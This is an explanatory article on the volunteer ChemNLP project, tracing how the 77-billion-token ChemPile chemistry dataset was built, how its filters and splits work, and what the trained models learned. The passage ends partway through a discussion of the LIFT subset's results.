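# ChemNLP: Kevin Maik Jablonka's work on open chemistry datasets and language models

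## What ChemNLP set out to do and who ran it

ChemNLP was a volunteer project, started in early 2023, to build a large open dataset for chemistry and train language models on it. The chemist Kevin Maik Jablonka and Michael Pieler, an independent researcher, led the project. They worked within OpenBioML, an online research community for machine learning in biology and chemistry. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, provided the computing power. The project's main output is the ChemPile, a dataset of 77 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An unrelated software library from NIST, the US standards institute, is also called ChemNLP.

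### Language models, and molecules as text

A language model predicts how a piece of text goes on. Software first cuts the text into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers, and the model then gives every possible next token a probability. In an example that Jablonka used in *Transforming Chemistry With Transformers* (2024), a set of workshop slides, the words "cat sat on a" give "mat" a probability of 97%. The probability of a whole text is the product of such predictions:

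P(t1, …, tN) = P(t1) × P(t2 | t1) × … × P(tN | t1, …, tN−1)

Here t1 to tN are the tokens in order, and the bar means "given". Training adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, until real text scores well on this measure. This might matter to a chemist because a model has to learn some facts about solvents to predict text about them well.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. Jablonka used Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, as the example. According to figures he borrowed from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, pretraining it took about 10 terabytes of text and 6,000 graphics processors running for 12 days, cost about $2 million, and produced a 140-gigabyte file of weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specific dataset, can take a day or less.

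A model has open weights if anyone can download the numbers it learned in training, and open data if anyone can download and inspect its training text under a stated licence. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 but not its training data, and OpenAI released neither for GPT-3. ChemNLP started from Pythia, a family of small models from the research group EleutherAI that had both open weights and open data.

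Molecules must be written as text before a text model can process them. The usual notation is SMILES, which represents a structure as a line of characters. Ethanol, for example, is written CCO, for two carbons and an oxygen, with the hydrogens left out. Parentheses mark side branches, and matching digits mark the two atoms where a ring closes. Other notations include systematic IUPAC names.

Jablonka used pancake recipes to explain the appeal of text. Conventional machine learning would take a table of recipes (minutes, bananas, millilitres of milk, eggs) and correlate the columns with a rating. If a cook adds that you must shake the pan only gently, the table has no column for that. Chemical data are full of similar remarks about how somebody made or treated a sample, and text can include them.

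### Jablonka and the GPT-3 study

Jablonka studied chemistry at TU Munich and then moved to EPFL in Lausanne, Switzerland, for a master's degree and a doctorate with Berend Smit. According to his own *Bio*, he now leads a research group at a Helmholtz institute in Jena for polymers in energy applications.

The work that led to ChemNLP began with the problem that chemists often have only a few dozen or a few hundred measurements, too few for most machine learning. Specialists had responded by designing a separate method for each application. In *Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2024), Jablonka, Schwaller, Ortega-Guerrero and Smit tried a much cruder approach. They turned each row of a table into a question and its answer, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the pairs, and then asked it about substances that were not in the table.

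One of the tables listed metal alloys. A question might be "What is the phase of Co1Cu1Fe1Ni1V1?", and the answer was whether this mix of cobalt, copper, iron, nickel and vanadium forms one uniform solid or separates into several. Jablonka and colleagues compared the results with those of dedicated models, including, for the alloys, a tree-based model that used hand-tuned features and about 1,000 data points. Across molecules, materials and reaction yields, the fine-tuned GPT-3 did about as well as the conventional methods or better, and its advantage was clearest where data were scarce. They could also reverse the question and ask for a molecule with a given property, which chemists call inverse design.

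GPT-3 dates from 2020 and later models have long overtaken it, so the study matters here mainly for the work it led to. Two of its weaknesses are relevant to ChemNLP. First, "GPT-3 is not familiar with most of the chemical literature," as Jablonka said in the University of Jena press release *GPT-3 for Chemical Research* (2024), and without fine-tuning its answers rarely went beyond Wikipedia. Second, OpenAI owned the model, so nobody outside the company could look at its training text or add to it.

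The second problem turned out to be avoidable. In *Assessment of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Real-World Chemistry and Material Science* (2024), Van Herck, Gil and colleagues repeated the approach with three models whose weights anyone can download: GPT-J-6B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Jablonka was one of the paper's three equal first authors. The team found that fine-tuning beat traditional machine learning in most cases on simple classification questions. On harder questions, the result depended on the size of the dataset and the type of question.

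By then ChemNLP was well under way. In *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, his account of a later project, Jablonka recalls that the fine-tuning work put him in touch with Pieler, and that the two of them launched ChemNLP "to train chemical foundation models in an open science setting". Developers train a foundation model without a specific task in mind and then adapt it to many. Jablonka and Pieler wanted a model already trained on most of the tables, along with the papers and textbooks, whereas the GPT-3 study had taught a general model one table at a time.

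### OpenBioML and Stability AI

Very few university groups could pay for that kind of training in 2023. OpenBioML, a community that described itself as an aspiring open laboratory, had access to Stability AI's cluster of more than 5,000 Nvidia A100 chips, hosted by Amazon Web Services (AWS). That is nominally close to the 6,000 processors in Jablonka's Llama 2 example, but Stability AI also supported several other communities. OpenBioML launched publicly in the autumn of 2022, and Kyle Wiggers covered the launch in TechCrunch's *Stability AI backs effort to bring machine learning to biomed*. Independent researchers led its projects, and it listed "reproducing closed-source research" among its activities.

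Niccolò Zanichelli, a computer science undergraduate at the University of Parma and one of OpenBioML's lead researchers, told TechCrunch that computational biologists already released much of their work openly but mostly worked in separate labs, and that a single lab rarely has enough computing power. Stability AI's motives were mixed. Its founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque, spoke of democratising AI but also said the company might commercialise OpenBioML's technology once it was advanced and safe enough.

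The three launch projects covered DNA sequence generation, protein structure prediction, and language models for biochemical sequences. ChemNLP was not one of them, but it was most similar to the language model project, BioLM, in which EleutherAI was a partner.

In the README for ChemNLP's code, OpenBioML said the project aimed to "create an extensive chemistry dataset" and use it to train language models for a wide range of chemistry applications. It also promised to give the result a recognisable name, which is how the dataset came to be called the ChemPile.

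### How a volunteer took part

Anyone could join through a Discord channel and pick a task from a public board on GitHub. OpenBioML's first contributing guide listed five people to contact for help. Pieler and Jablonka jointly handled the structured data, the tokenisers and the sampling of training text. Bethany Connolly handled model evaluation, Jack Butler model training and Mark Worrall model adaptations. All three worked at Faculty, a London AI company.

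The most useful thing a volunteer could do was add a dataset. The guide's worked example was AqSolDB, a collection of measurements of how well compounds dissolve in water. To add it, a volunteer opened an issue on GitHub to claim it, so that two people didn't do the same work, and made a personal copy of the code. The volunteer then added a folder with two files to that copy. The first file described the dataset in a fixed format, with the meaning and units of each column, the data's licence and source, and several ordinary names for the property, such as "aqueous solubility" and "solubility in water". The second was a short program to fetch the original data, remove duplicates and drop useless columns. The volunteer then submitted the folder as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it is added. A later version of the guide, from ChemNLP, also included an instruction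 to run the project's automatic tests before submitting.

The core team collected the programs and ran them on its own machines, so volunteers didn't have to upload the cleaned data and could contribute datasets too big for their laptops. This approach also makes it possible to trace each finished table back to its source.

Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) report in *ChemPile* that at least one other domain expert reviewed each pull request for the tabular data. This is a decent safeguard against mislabelled units or misread columns, but it does little to catch errors in the original measurements, which a reviewer can't see from a description file.

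Members who wanted to train models requested access, wrote a configuration file naming the model and the data, and submitted it to the queue on Stability AI's cluster. ChemNLP's *Running an experiment* gives an example that uses a single machine with four processors. According to a planning note, *Models*, the team meant to compare an unmodified model with one that had some of its weights trained on chemistry data and one that had all of its weights trained on it. A fourth type, with extra training to follow instructions, is crossed out in the note.

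### From the first runs to NeurIPS

The dates show a quick start on models and a much longer haul on data.

- **February 2023.** The GitHub repository dates from 13 February, according to Ecosyste.ms' *ChemNLP project*. In the same month Jablonka and his co-authors posted the first version of the GPT-3 study, under the title *Is GPT-3 all you need for low-data discovery in chemistry?*
- **April 2023.** The team prepared 10,934 articles from ChemRxiv, a server for chemistry preprints, which OpenBioML put at about 0.16 billion tokens. By 20 April the first scores were in, for Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights (*Baseline results* has the charts).
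- **May and June 2023.** On 2 May the team compared the largest of these models before and after its chemistry training. In mid-June it moved on to mixtures of Wikipedia, biomedical abstracts and SMILES, 1 billion tokens at first and, by 22 June, 4 billion, as recorded in *1B models grid search over 4B tokens*.
- **2024 and early 2025.** Members gathered textbooks, lecture transcripts and olympiad problems. The last change to the code before release went in on 21 April 2025.
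- **May 2025.** Mirza and colleagues posted the ChemPile preprint, with "over 75 billion tokens".
- **Late 2025.** The paper appeared at NeurIPS, in the track for datasets and benchmarks. A newly added set of chemistry conversations had brought the total to 77 billion.

The finished dataset is nearly 500 times the size of the one behind the April 2023 runs.

### Who paid after 2023

Stability AI, meanwhile, was running out of money. An internal forecast seen by Forbes and quoted by OSnews had the company spending $99 million on computing in 2023 while it underpaid its AWS bills. By the end of that year it owed millions to AWS, Google Cloud and CoreWeave, according to The Deep Dive's account of the Forbes reporting. Fortune (2024) reported that Mostaque left in March 2024 after fights with investors and a staff exodus. A month later the new management cut about 20 jobs, a tenth of the workforce,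 according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

This may be why the training logs stop in June 2023. The dates fit, but the evidence is thin. Neither Stability AI nor OpenBioML seems to have announced an end to the arrangement, and in the 2025 paper Mirza and colleagues still thank the company for its cluster. The logs may instead stop because Jablonka was finishing a doctorate and starting a research group around this time, and the search for a way to test the models had grown into a separate project, ChemBench. OpenBioML appears to have gradually become inactive without formally closing. Its page on Hugging Face, the site where researchers share models and datasets, went about two years without an update.

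The centre of the work moved to Jena. Pieler had led the development of the software that turns tables into sentences, and Jablonka and Adrian Mirza later reworked it. Mirza, Nawaf Alampara and Martiño Ríos-García, all in Jablonka's group, compiled the final dataset, the ChemPile. But the paper has 15 authors, including all five of the original contacts and researchers in Ankara, Toronto, Jülich, Lausanne and Cambridge.

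By then, research funders had taken over from the start-up. Mirza and colleagues name the Carl Zeiss Foundation as a main funding source and also credit Intel and Merck, through their joint programme AWASES. Jablonka also had support from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, and belongs to a materials data consortium that the German Research Foundation funds. Several co-authors had their own Swiss, German or EU grants.

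Ecosyste.ms counted 159 stars (users' bookmarks), 45 forks and 129 open issues for the ChemNLP repository on 26 April 2025. A fork is the personal copy a contributor makes before changing anything, so the number of forks roughly indicates how many people at least took this first step. Contributors also opened an issue for each dataset they planned to add, so some of the open issues may be for datasets that nobody finished.

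## How the ChemPile dataset was built

The ChemPile has eight subsets. Two come from tables that volunteers added through GitHub, and the rest come from textbooks, journal articles, computer code, online forums and the output of other language models. In slides for a NeurIPS talk in October 2025, Mirza and colleagues said that one reason for the project was the lack of modularity in earlier chemistry data. Users can download any subset alone or mix several in any proportions.

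| Subset | Tokens | Share | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT | 29.4 billion | 38% | Data tables turned into sentences |
| Code | 18.0 billion | 23% | Program files from public collections, picked by keyword |
| mLIFT | 15.0 billion | 19% | Data tables again, with extra notations and a picture of each molecule |
| Paper | 14.1 billion | 18% | Journal articles, abstracts and preprints |
| Instruction | 396 million | 0.5% | Conversations that GPT-4o-mini wrote from other subsets |
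| Education | 130 million | 0.2% | Textbooks, lectures and olympiad problems |
| Reasoning | 20 million | 0.03% | Stack Exchange forums, plus spectra worked through by Claude and DeepSeek |
| Caption | 10.3 million | 0.01% | Textbook images with their captions |

In "mLIFT", the "m" stands for multimodal and "LIFT" for language-interfaced fine-tuning. Mirza and colleagues counted the tokens with GPT-2's tokeniser, so a newer model's tokeniser would give somewhat different totals.

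The two table-based subsets make up about 58% of ChemPile's tokens, while textbooks and lectures make up under 0.2%, a ratio of about 340 to 1. Mirza and colleagues describe the dataset as mirroring the way a chemist learns, from textbooks through research papers to problem solving. It contains all of these kinds of material, but anyone who wants a mix closer to what a student reads has to change the proportions.

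### From a table row to a sentence

The sampling engine, a Python program of more than 800 lines, writes the sentences. For each dataset, it reads the cleaned table and a metadata file, which contains the volunteer's description of the table and templates, which are sentences with slots in them. Contributors wrote 1,636 templates by hand.

One of the tables covers BACE-1, an enzyme that drug companies have tried to block in the hope of treating Alzheimer's disease. It lists molecules and, for each one, a 1 if the molecule inhibits the enzyme and a 0 if it doesn't. The engine works through one of the templates for this table as follows:

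1. `The {#compound|chemical!}` offers a choice of words, and the engine picks one at random, in this case "compound".
2. `with the {SMILES__description}` has a double underscore, which points to the metadata file. The description there is simply "SMILES".
3. `of {SMILES#}` has a hash mark after the column name, which points to the table. The engine copies in the molecule's string.
4. `{#shows|exhibits|displays!}` is another random choice, and gives "exhibits".
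5. `{BACE_inhibition#no &NULL}` takes care of negation. The engine writes "no" if the table has a 0 and nothing if it has a 1. This molecule has a 1.
6. `{BACE_inhibition__names__noun}` fetches the noun form of the property from the metadata file.

The result is "The compound with the SMILES of … exhibits inhibition of the human beta-secretase 1 (BACE-1)", where the ellipsis replaces more than 60 characters of SMILES. The same row also lists the molecule's potency as 9.15 on a logarithmic scale. This is very strong, since a concentration of about 0.7 nanomolar halves the enzyme's activity. This template uses only the yes-or-no column, so a different template is needed to include the potency value.

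Templates can also go from property to molecule. In another BACE example, the task is to create a SMILES for a molecule that is "not inhibitory of the human beta-secretase 1", and the answer is `Nc1nccc2ccccc12`, a small molecule with two fused rings. This is a strange training example because nearly every molecule would be a correct answer. The task makes much more sense for properties that few molecules have.

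Some templates produce plain statements, others produce a task with its answer, and others produce multiple-choice questions. For multiple-choice questions, the engine draws between two and five options, labels them with letters or numbers, and identifies the correct ones. Some questions have several correct options or none. The engine stores the template type with the output so researchers can test which kind of phrasing helps a model most.

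LIFT has 185 million entries, an average of about 113,000 per template. Synonyms add some variety, but Mirza and colleagues concede that the templates are "probably not diverse enough". A model will soon learn the sentence frames, and after that only the molecules and values will be new to it. Some of the values were calculated, not measured experimentally. For example, one entry gives the energy needed to excite methane (SMILES: `C`) as 0.433 atomic units, according to a named quantum chemistry method.

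### Why each molecule appears in several notations

Mirza and colleagues say there is no consensus on which notation is best for training, so for every table entry in mLIFT they computed SMILES, IUPAC names, InChI (a standard identifier from the chemists' union IUPAC) and SELFIES (a notation in which every string decodes to a valid molecule). They also added a drawing in one of various styles, which is why mLIFT takes up 155 of the dataset's 257 gigabytes.

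The IUPAC names were hard to generate because open software can turn a name into a structure but not, at this scale, a structure into a name. Mirza and colleagues trained a translation model to do this, with an accuracy of about 91%, and checked its output with OPSIN, an open program that converts names back into SMILES. In the one mLIFT record that they print, the InChI column contains an InChIKey, a short fixed-length code computed from the InChI. Nobody can work out a structure from that code alone.

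To see whether the choice of notation matters, they ran a test with an embedding model from OpenAI. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The team took 5,000 pairs of molecules and measured how similar the two embeddings in each pair were. They then compared this with the Tanimoto similarity, a standard measure of how alike two structures are:

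T = c / (a + b − c)

Here a and b are the numbers of structural features in the two molecules, and c is the number they share. The value ranges from 0 for sets with no features in common to 1 for identical sets.

If the embedding model had learned some chemistry from the notation, the two measures would be correlated. The correlation was 0.72 for IUPAC names, 0.59 for InChI, 0.52 for SMILES and 0.45 for SELFIES. The embeddings therefore account for about half of the variation for IUPAC names and about a quarter for SMILES (the squares of the correlations). This difference is far too large to be due to chance.

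This is probably because IUPAC names look more like ordinary language. A name such as "2-methylpropanamide" contains pieces that also appear in papers, whereas a general-purpose tokeniser splits SMILES strings at chemically meaningless points. But the test only covers a model already trained on a lot of English. A model trained from the start on billions of SMILES tokens might handle them much better, and the ChemPile makes it possible to test this.

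### Filters and expert review

Mirza and colleagues write that the dataset is the result of "hundreds of hours of expert curation" and that domain specialists manually reviewed each subset. Even a thousand hours would leave about 14 milliseconds for each of its 260 million documents, so the experts must have spent most of their time on templates, column descriptions and keyword lists, and looked at samples of the output. That works well for the tables, where one good template produces thousands of good sentences. Filters selected the articles and code, and the published samples suggest that these filters were permissive.

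About 94% of the Paper subset comes from Europe PMC, a database of life-science literature with 27 million abstracts and 5 million full articles. To find the chemistry documents, the team trained a classifier based on BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model. The training examples came from CAMEL, a collection of problems and solutions written by language models, with 20,000 examples each for chemistry, biology, physics, maths and code. The team ran the classifier on up to five overlapping chunks from the start of each document, roughly the first 2,400 tokens, and averaged the results.

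On about 150 entries that the team labelled by hand, the classifier had an F1 score of about 0.77 for chemistry. F1 combines precision, the share of selected documents that belong, with recall, the share of relevant documents that the filter finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the two were equal, almost a quarter of the selected documents would be wrong. The test entries also came from mathematical web pages, which have little in common with medical abstracts, so the score on the real material could be quite different.

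The sample record that Mirza and colleagues print for this subset is an abstract about whether American health insurers should use treatment guidelines to decide which specialty drugs to pay for. It contains no chemistry, but the classifier labelled it chemistry with 99.8% confidence. The record's scores for the five subjects add up to 1, which suggests that the classifier had to divide its confidence among them, with no option for "none of these". Of the five, chemistry is arguably the closest to drug reimbursement.

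The totals suggest that the filter let in many abstracts from outside chemistry, not just one bad record. According to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, 10.4 million abstracts passed the filter, nearly 40% of everything in a life-science database. Some of these belong, since a broad definition of chemistry includes biochemistry and much of pharmacology. The preprints also lean towards medicine. The page lists 451 million tokens from medRxiv, a server for health research, and 210 million from ChemRxiv.

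The Code subset, which is larger than the Paper subset, relies on an even simpler filter. The team searched two big collections of public code for the names of scientific programs, such as GROMACS for simulating molecules and RDKit for handling structures. Two of the names, VisIt (a visualisation tool) and Gaussian (a quantum chemistry package), are also everyday words in programming, and the search evidently ignores capitalisation. Of the 15 files in the preview on Hugging Face, seven matched only one of these two words and have nothing to do with chemistry, materials or biology. They include a database library, a link shortener and a connector for accounting software.

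These rows don't give a reliable error rate, because they are the first in the smaller of the two collections, which holds about a tenth of the subset's tokens. But both collections used the same keyword list, and a filter that accepts any file containing the word "visit" will pick up a lot of web software. Mirza and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so near-copies remain. The unrelated files should at least be easy to find, because each entry lists the keywords it matched.

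For captions, the team took images from LibreTexts Chemistry, an open textbook library, and dropped those with descriptions shorter than 200 characters. They argue that the material is reliable because it comes from peer-reviewed courses. The printed sample is a brain image with a caption on mild cognitive impairment, "a state between normal ageing and dementia". The caption may well be accurate, but a model won't learn chemistry from it. The minimum length does little to exclude captions like this one, because it also counts image credits, which can be long, as this one is.

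### Text from other language models

Several commercial language models helped write the smaller subsets. Their output makes up less than 1% of the dataset's tokens but includes most of its step-by-step explanations.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced the whole Instruction subset. Mirza and colleagues had it rewrite the Education and Reasoning subsets and 100 million tokens of papers as conversations averaging eight turns. They asked for different styles, including encyclopedic, technical and "engaging". They reviewed random samples by hand and note that the quality depends heavily on the model.

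The Education subset includes 114 million tokens from LibreTexts in the textbooks' original wording. For the YouTube lectures, Mirza and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the raw transcripts as tidy lectures and translate those in other languages, with a prompt that included the instruction "feel free to fill knowledge gaps". The rewriting repairs technical terms that automatic transcription tends to garble, but it also lets the model add statements that no lecturer made, which a reader can identify only by checking the video. They used Google's Gemini only to match US chemistry olympiad questions from 2003 to 2024 with their solutions. A manual check of 50 found no wrong pairings and only a few small errors, such as a Δ that had become an A.

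The Reasoning subset is mostly human writing from Stack Exchange, with 12 million tokens from the physics forum and 7 million from the chemistry forum. The remaining 2 million or so tokens are solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 wrote to a classic student exercise, identifying a molecule from its spectra. Claude received one spectrum and four candidate molecules. DeepSeek-R1 received three spectra and the molecular formula, and in some versions had to propose the structure without any candidates.

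The printed sample is one of Claude's. The spectrum shows one group of nine hydrogen atoms and one of six, and Claude chooses `CC(C)=C(N)C(C)(C)C`. That looks like the right answer, since no other candidate has both groups. But Claude also gives "No NH protons" as a reason, and the N in that string is an amino group, which has two hydrogens on its nitrogen. Claude had just ruled out another candidate partly because it contained amino groups.

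Mirza and colleagues checked the final answers with software that compares the structures. This solution passes such a check, so its flawed argument goes into the training data as an example of good reasoning. The DeepSeek entries have a label for whether the answer was right, which lets users drop the failures, but the Claude entries don't. Some of these mistakes may be repeated in the conversations, since GPT-4o-mini worked from the Reasoning subset too.

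### Separating training data from test data

A fair test of a model uses molecules that it hasn't seen in training. Excluding identical molecules isn't enough, because drug chemists often make dozens of variants of one compound, and a model that has memorized some of them can do well on a new one. The usual remedy is to split the data by scaffold, which scikit-fingerprints' *Dataset splits*, the manual of a chemistry software library, defines as the "backbone" of a molecule, built from its connected ring systems. All molecules with the same scaffold go into the same part of the split. TDC's *Overview of Dataset Splits*, from a project that collects drug-discovery datasets, rates this as harder than a random split, though in practice the difference is sometimes small.

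Mirza and colleagues write that they pooled the molecules from all the tables and split them by scaffold. However, the pseudocode in their paper gathers the molecules into one list, shuffles it and cuts it into parts for training, validation and testing. Any row that contains a test molecule then goes to the test set. This is labelled a scaffold split in the comments, but no step computes a scaffold. The full script on GitHub, which the pseudocode summarises, may include the missing step. Until somebody confirms that, it is safer to assume that the split keeps test molecules out of the training set, but not their close relatives.

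In the preprint's pseudocode, Mirza and colleagues randomly assigned each row without a test or validation molecule to a split, one table at a time. This was a more serious problem, because a molecule from the training list could end up in the training set for one table and the test set for another. The published version fixes this by sending all rows without a test or validation molecule to training. It is unclear which version produced the downloadable files.

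Mirza and colleagues removed duplicates from the protein data and from tables without molecules or protein sequences, then split each at random. A test molecule can still appear by name in a training article, perhaps with its measured value. They list recognizing chemicals in papers as future work, partly because it would help remove duplicates.

### Size compared with other chemistry datasets

In 2025 Mirza and colleagues called the ChemPile the largest open curated chemical corpus they knew of. The closest competitor in their comparison was the 34-billion-token training data of ChemDFM, a chemistry model from 2024. They described that data as almost entirely papers and textbooks. The ChemPile is more than twice as large overall, but it contains only about 14 billion tokens of papers and textbooks, less than half as many as ChemDFM's training data.

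They also argue that the ChemPile is unusually diverse. They computed embeddings for samples from it and from other chemistry datasets, and found that the ChemPile embeddings covered a wider area than those of many of the other datasets combined. The variety of sources must explain much of this. But unrelated text, such as insurance abstracts and accounting software, would also spread the embeddings out, so the measure can't distinguish a broad chemistry dataset from one that includes material from other fields.

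The ChemPile collection that Mirza and colleagues maintain on Hugging Face is a little smaller than the version described in their paper. It lists 176 million rows for LIFT, compared with 185 million in the paper, and 51.5 million for mLIFT, compared with 61.6 million. Anyone can download the data and inspect it, including the insurance abstract, whereas ChemDFM's developers never released their 34 billion tokens of training data.

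## What the trained models learned

OpenBioML started the first training runs in April 2023, and they continued into August. In a second round two years later, Jablonka's group used small samples of the finished ChemPile to improve an existing model.

The 2023 results are in a set of online logs. Most of the logs don't mention ChemNLP, but they are almost certainly the project's own, because the same workspace contains OpenBioML's evaluation guide, with instructions for running ChemNLP's code from a folder called "proj-chemnlp".

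### Pythia in the spring of 2023

Biderman's *Pythia* describes a suite of 16 models, with 154 partly trained checkpoints, for controlled research. This suited ChemNLP, which could compare each chemistry-trained model with the exact model it had started from.

In April the team trained models of up to 1 billion parameters for a single pass over the still uncleaned ChemRxiv text. In May it trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 300 million tokens from Elsevier, Wikipedia and abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature.

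The science tests came from MMLU, a large collection of four-option exam questions in subjects such as college chemistry. Another test, LAMBADA, measures how often a model predicts the missing last word of a passage from a novel. The team included it, though it is unrelated to chemistry, because a model trained only on papers can get worse at ordinary English.

MMLU was a poor choice for models this small. Models with fewer than about 1 billion weights score around 25% on it, which is essentially random, according to TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, a blog for a competition on evaluating models early in training. A small change in the college chemistry score would therefore have meant very little.

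The June runs used the 1-billion-parameter model. When trained on a mix of Wikipedia, abstracts, and SMILES, the model kept its LAMBADA score. It learned to complete SMILES strings but got no better at questions about the periodic table, which the team had not trained it to answer. In another set of runs without Wikipedia, the abstracts were enough to preserve the LAMBADA score.

### Two tests with molecules

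The team wrote two tests of its own. In CompleteSmile, the model receives the start of a SMILES string and must complete it to form a valid molecule. For example, `c1ccc` opens a ring without closing it, and adding `cc1` gives benzene. Any valid molecule counts, so the task tests SMILES grammar and requires very little chemistry.

IsSmile asks whether a string is a valid molecule and checks whether the model gives "Yes" or "No" the higher probability.

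To find out what kind of training helps, the team trained five versions of the model, each on 1 billion tokens of PubMed abstracts and SMILES. The SMILES made up between 1.6% and 5.4% of the mixture. The team trained some versions on statements that a string was a valid molecule, or that a broken string wasn't. It trained others on yes-or-no questions and their answers, worded as in IsSmile, and one version on all three kinds of text.

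The team concluded that the model learned these tasks only if it was explicitly trained for them, probably because the model was small and the data limited. The version trained on all three kinds of text did better at CompleteSmile than the version trained on only the two kinds of statement, although both saw the same molecules. The team attributed this to the questions acting as a second pass over the SMILES.

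The IsSmile result is weaker than it looks because the right answer in the logged pseudocode is always "Yes", so a model that always answers "Yes" gets a perfect score. This may also explain why the IsSmile score fell in mid-June after training on SMILES, a drop the team called "strange". If the scoring was the same then, the drop means only that the model had shifted towards "No". The team could have fixed this by adding broken strings to the test, and it already had some in its training data.

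### From 45 billion to 250 billion tokens of papers

In July the team trained the 1-billion-weight model on far more text: 45 billion tokens of full papers from PubMed Central, in two passes. It wanted to measure the model's "ability to speak like a scientist", and used perplexity for this:

perplexity = P(t1, …, tN)^(−1/N)

Here P is the probability that the model gives to a whole text of N tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between 20 equally likely continuations, so lower is better. (The team calculated it per word.)

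*1B New BioMed Benchmarks* reports that the model's perplexity on full papers fell from 23.6 to 19.6, meaning it predicted them better, but on abstracts it only fell from 22.5 to 22.1. Its score on HeadQA, a set of questions from Spanish exams for health professionals, did not improve, going from 28.9% to 28.4% with a standard error of 0.9 points. One likely reason is that Pythia had already trained on the papers. *1B model 45B PubMed papers* adds that scores fell significantly on LAMBADA and on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and calls this "an ominous sign" for the team's next planned run.

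That run used 250 billion tokens of text from Europe PMC, in several passes over the same material. This is more than three times the size of the ChemPile and close to the roughly 300 billion tokens used in Pythia's original pretraining. *Mid Training Evaluation for 1B EuroPMC* lists four spikes in the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text. The LAMBADA score fell throughout the run and was almost zero at one of the spikes.

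The results were somewhat better a week later. *EuroPMC v0 0 shot Evaluation* reports that the model scored about 10% above the original Pythia on college biology, improved erratically on college chemistry, and gained 1 to 2% on HeadQA. It is hard to know how much of this improvement is real. The biology test has about 150 questions, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of around 5 points. If the 10% gain is in percentage points, it is borderline. If it is relative, it amounts to only 2 or 3 points, which is indistinguishable from noise. The chemistry test is even smaller. HeadQA has more than 2,750 questions, but a gain of 1 or 2 points is still only about one standard error of the difference, or slightly more.

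### Why the team built ChemBench

Jablonka recalls in *Behind the ChemBench Paper* that he looked for an existing test for a general chemistry model and found nothing suitable. He and Philippe Schwaller, a chemist at EPFL, began to collect questions. Everyone in Jablonka's new group wrote or reviewed questions daily as a team-building exercise. The project took months, not the weeks he had expected. The software had to handle answers in scientific notation or Roman numerals, and the human participants needed a website that drew the molecules, because most chemists don't find SMILES intuitive.

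The test has more than 2,700 questions. Körner reports in *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry* that the team compared the models with 19 chemists, who could use Google and chemistry programs for part of the test. The models had no such help, except for two agents with tools, which did worse than the best models. Some models beat the chemists even on very demanding textbook-style questions.

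But the models' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. When asked to predict NMR spectra, for example, the models gave confident answers that sometimes contained basic errors, while the chemists hesitated more and sometimes said they weren't sure. Jablonka also concluded that chemists should reconsider what their exams test if models can pass them so easily. The comparison appeared in Nature Chemistry in 2025 and covered models such as GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

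*A Resource for Chemistry-Specific Language Modeling* describes a different test, also called ChemBench, from the developers of a model called ChemLLM. It has 4,100 multiple-choice questions on nine tasks, and its scores aren't comparable with those on the other ChemBench.

### Adapters trained on the ChemPile

For the 2025 experiments, Mirza and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about 7 billion weights. They mostly used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a table of weights W, the new weights are:

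W′ = W + B × A

B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide, so they contain few numbers. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 128,000, less than 1% of that number. ChemNLP had already worked on a related method in 2023, according to OpenBioML's *Add (IA)^3 to model training pipeline*.

Mirza and colleagues trained separate adapters on different subsets, with up to 100 million tokens each, and combined them in two ways.

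In the ensemble, every adapter produces an answer and the program keeps the one with the lowest perplexity. Suppose one adapter gives the two tokens of its answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and another gives its two tokens 0.6 and 0.5. The perplexities are 1.18 and 1.83, so the program keeps the first answer. In effect, it chooses the answer from the most confident adapter, which is a little awkward given what ChemBench found about confidence. The method also requires generating several answers to every question.

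The merge instead blends the adapters into one, with equal weights, before the model answers any questions. The model then generates only one answer per question.

The table shows ChemBench scores as the fraction of questions answered correctly.

| Training | Tokens | Total | Organic | Inorganic | General | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen model) | – | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
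| Paper | 100 million | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Education | 100 million | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| LIFT | 100 million | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Instruction | 100 million | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Ensemble | 395 million | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Merge | 315 million | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Both combinations beat any adapter used alone. Mirza and colleagues described the increase from 0.43 to 0.47 as a 9% improvement, which is relative to the original score; the absolute gain is four percentage points. They called this the state of the art for models with 7 billion weights.

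They report one score per set-up, with no repeats or error bars. On a test of this size, chance in the choice of questions gives a standard error of about one point, so a four-point gain is probably real for these models. But a single run can't show how much the result depends on which 100 million tokens were used for training. I would also want to see a control, such as adapters trained on ordinary text or on another chemistry dataset, before crediting the gain to the quality of the ChemPile. The same group built both the dataset and the test, so it would be worth checking them for overlap.

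### What the tables did to the model

The most surprising result came from LIFT, which trains a model on sentences made from data tables. It lowered the inorganic score from 0.57 to 0.37 and the general chemistry score from 0.44 to 0.35, yet the reported total stayed at 0.43.

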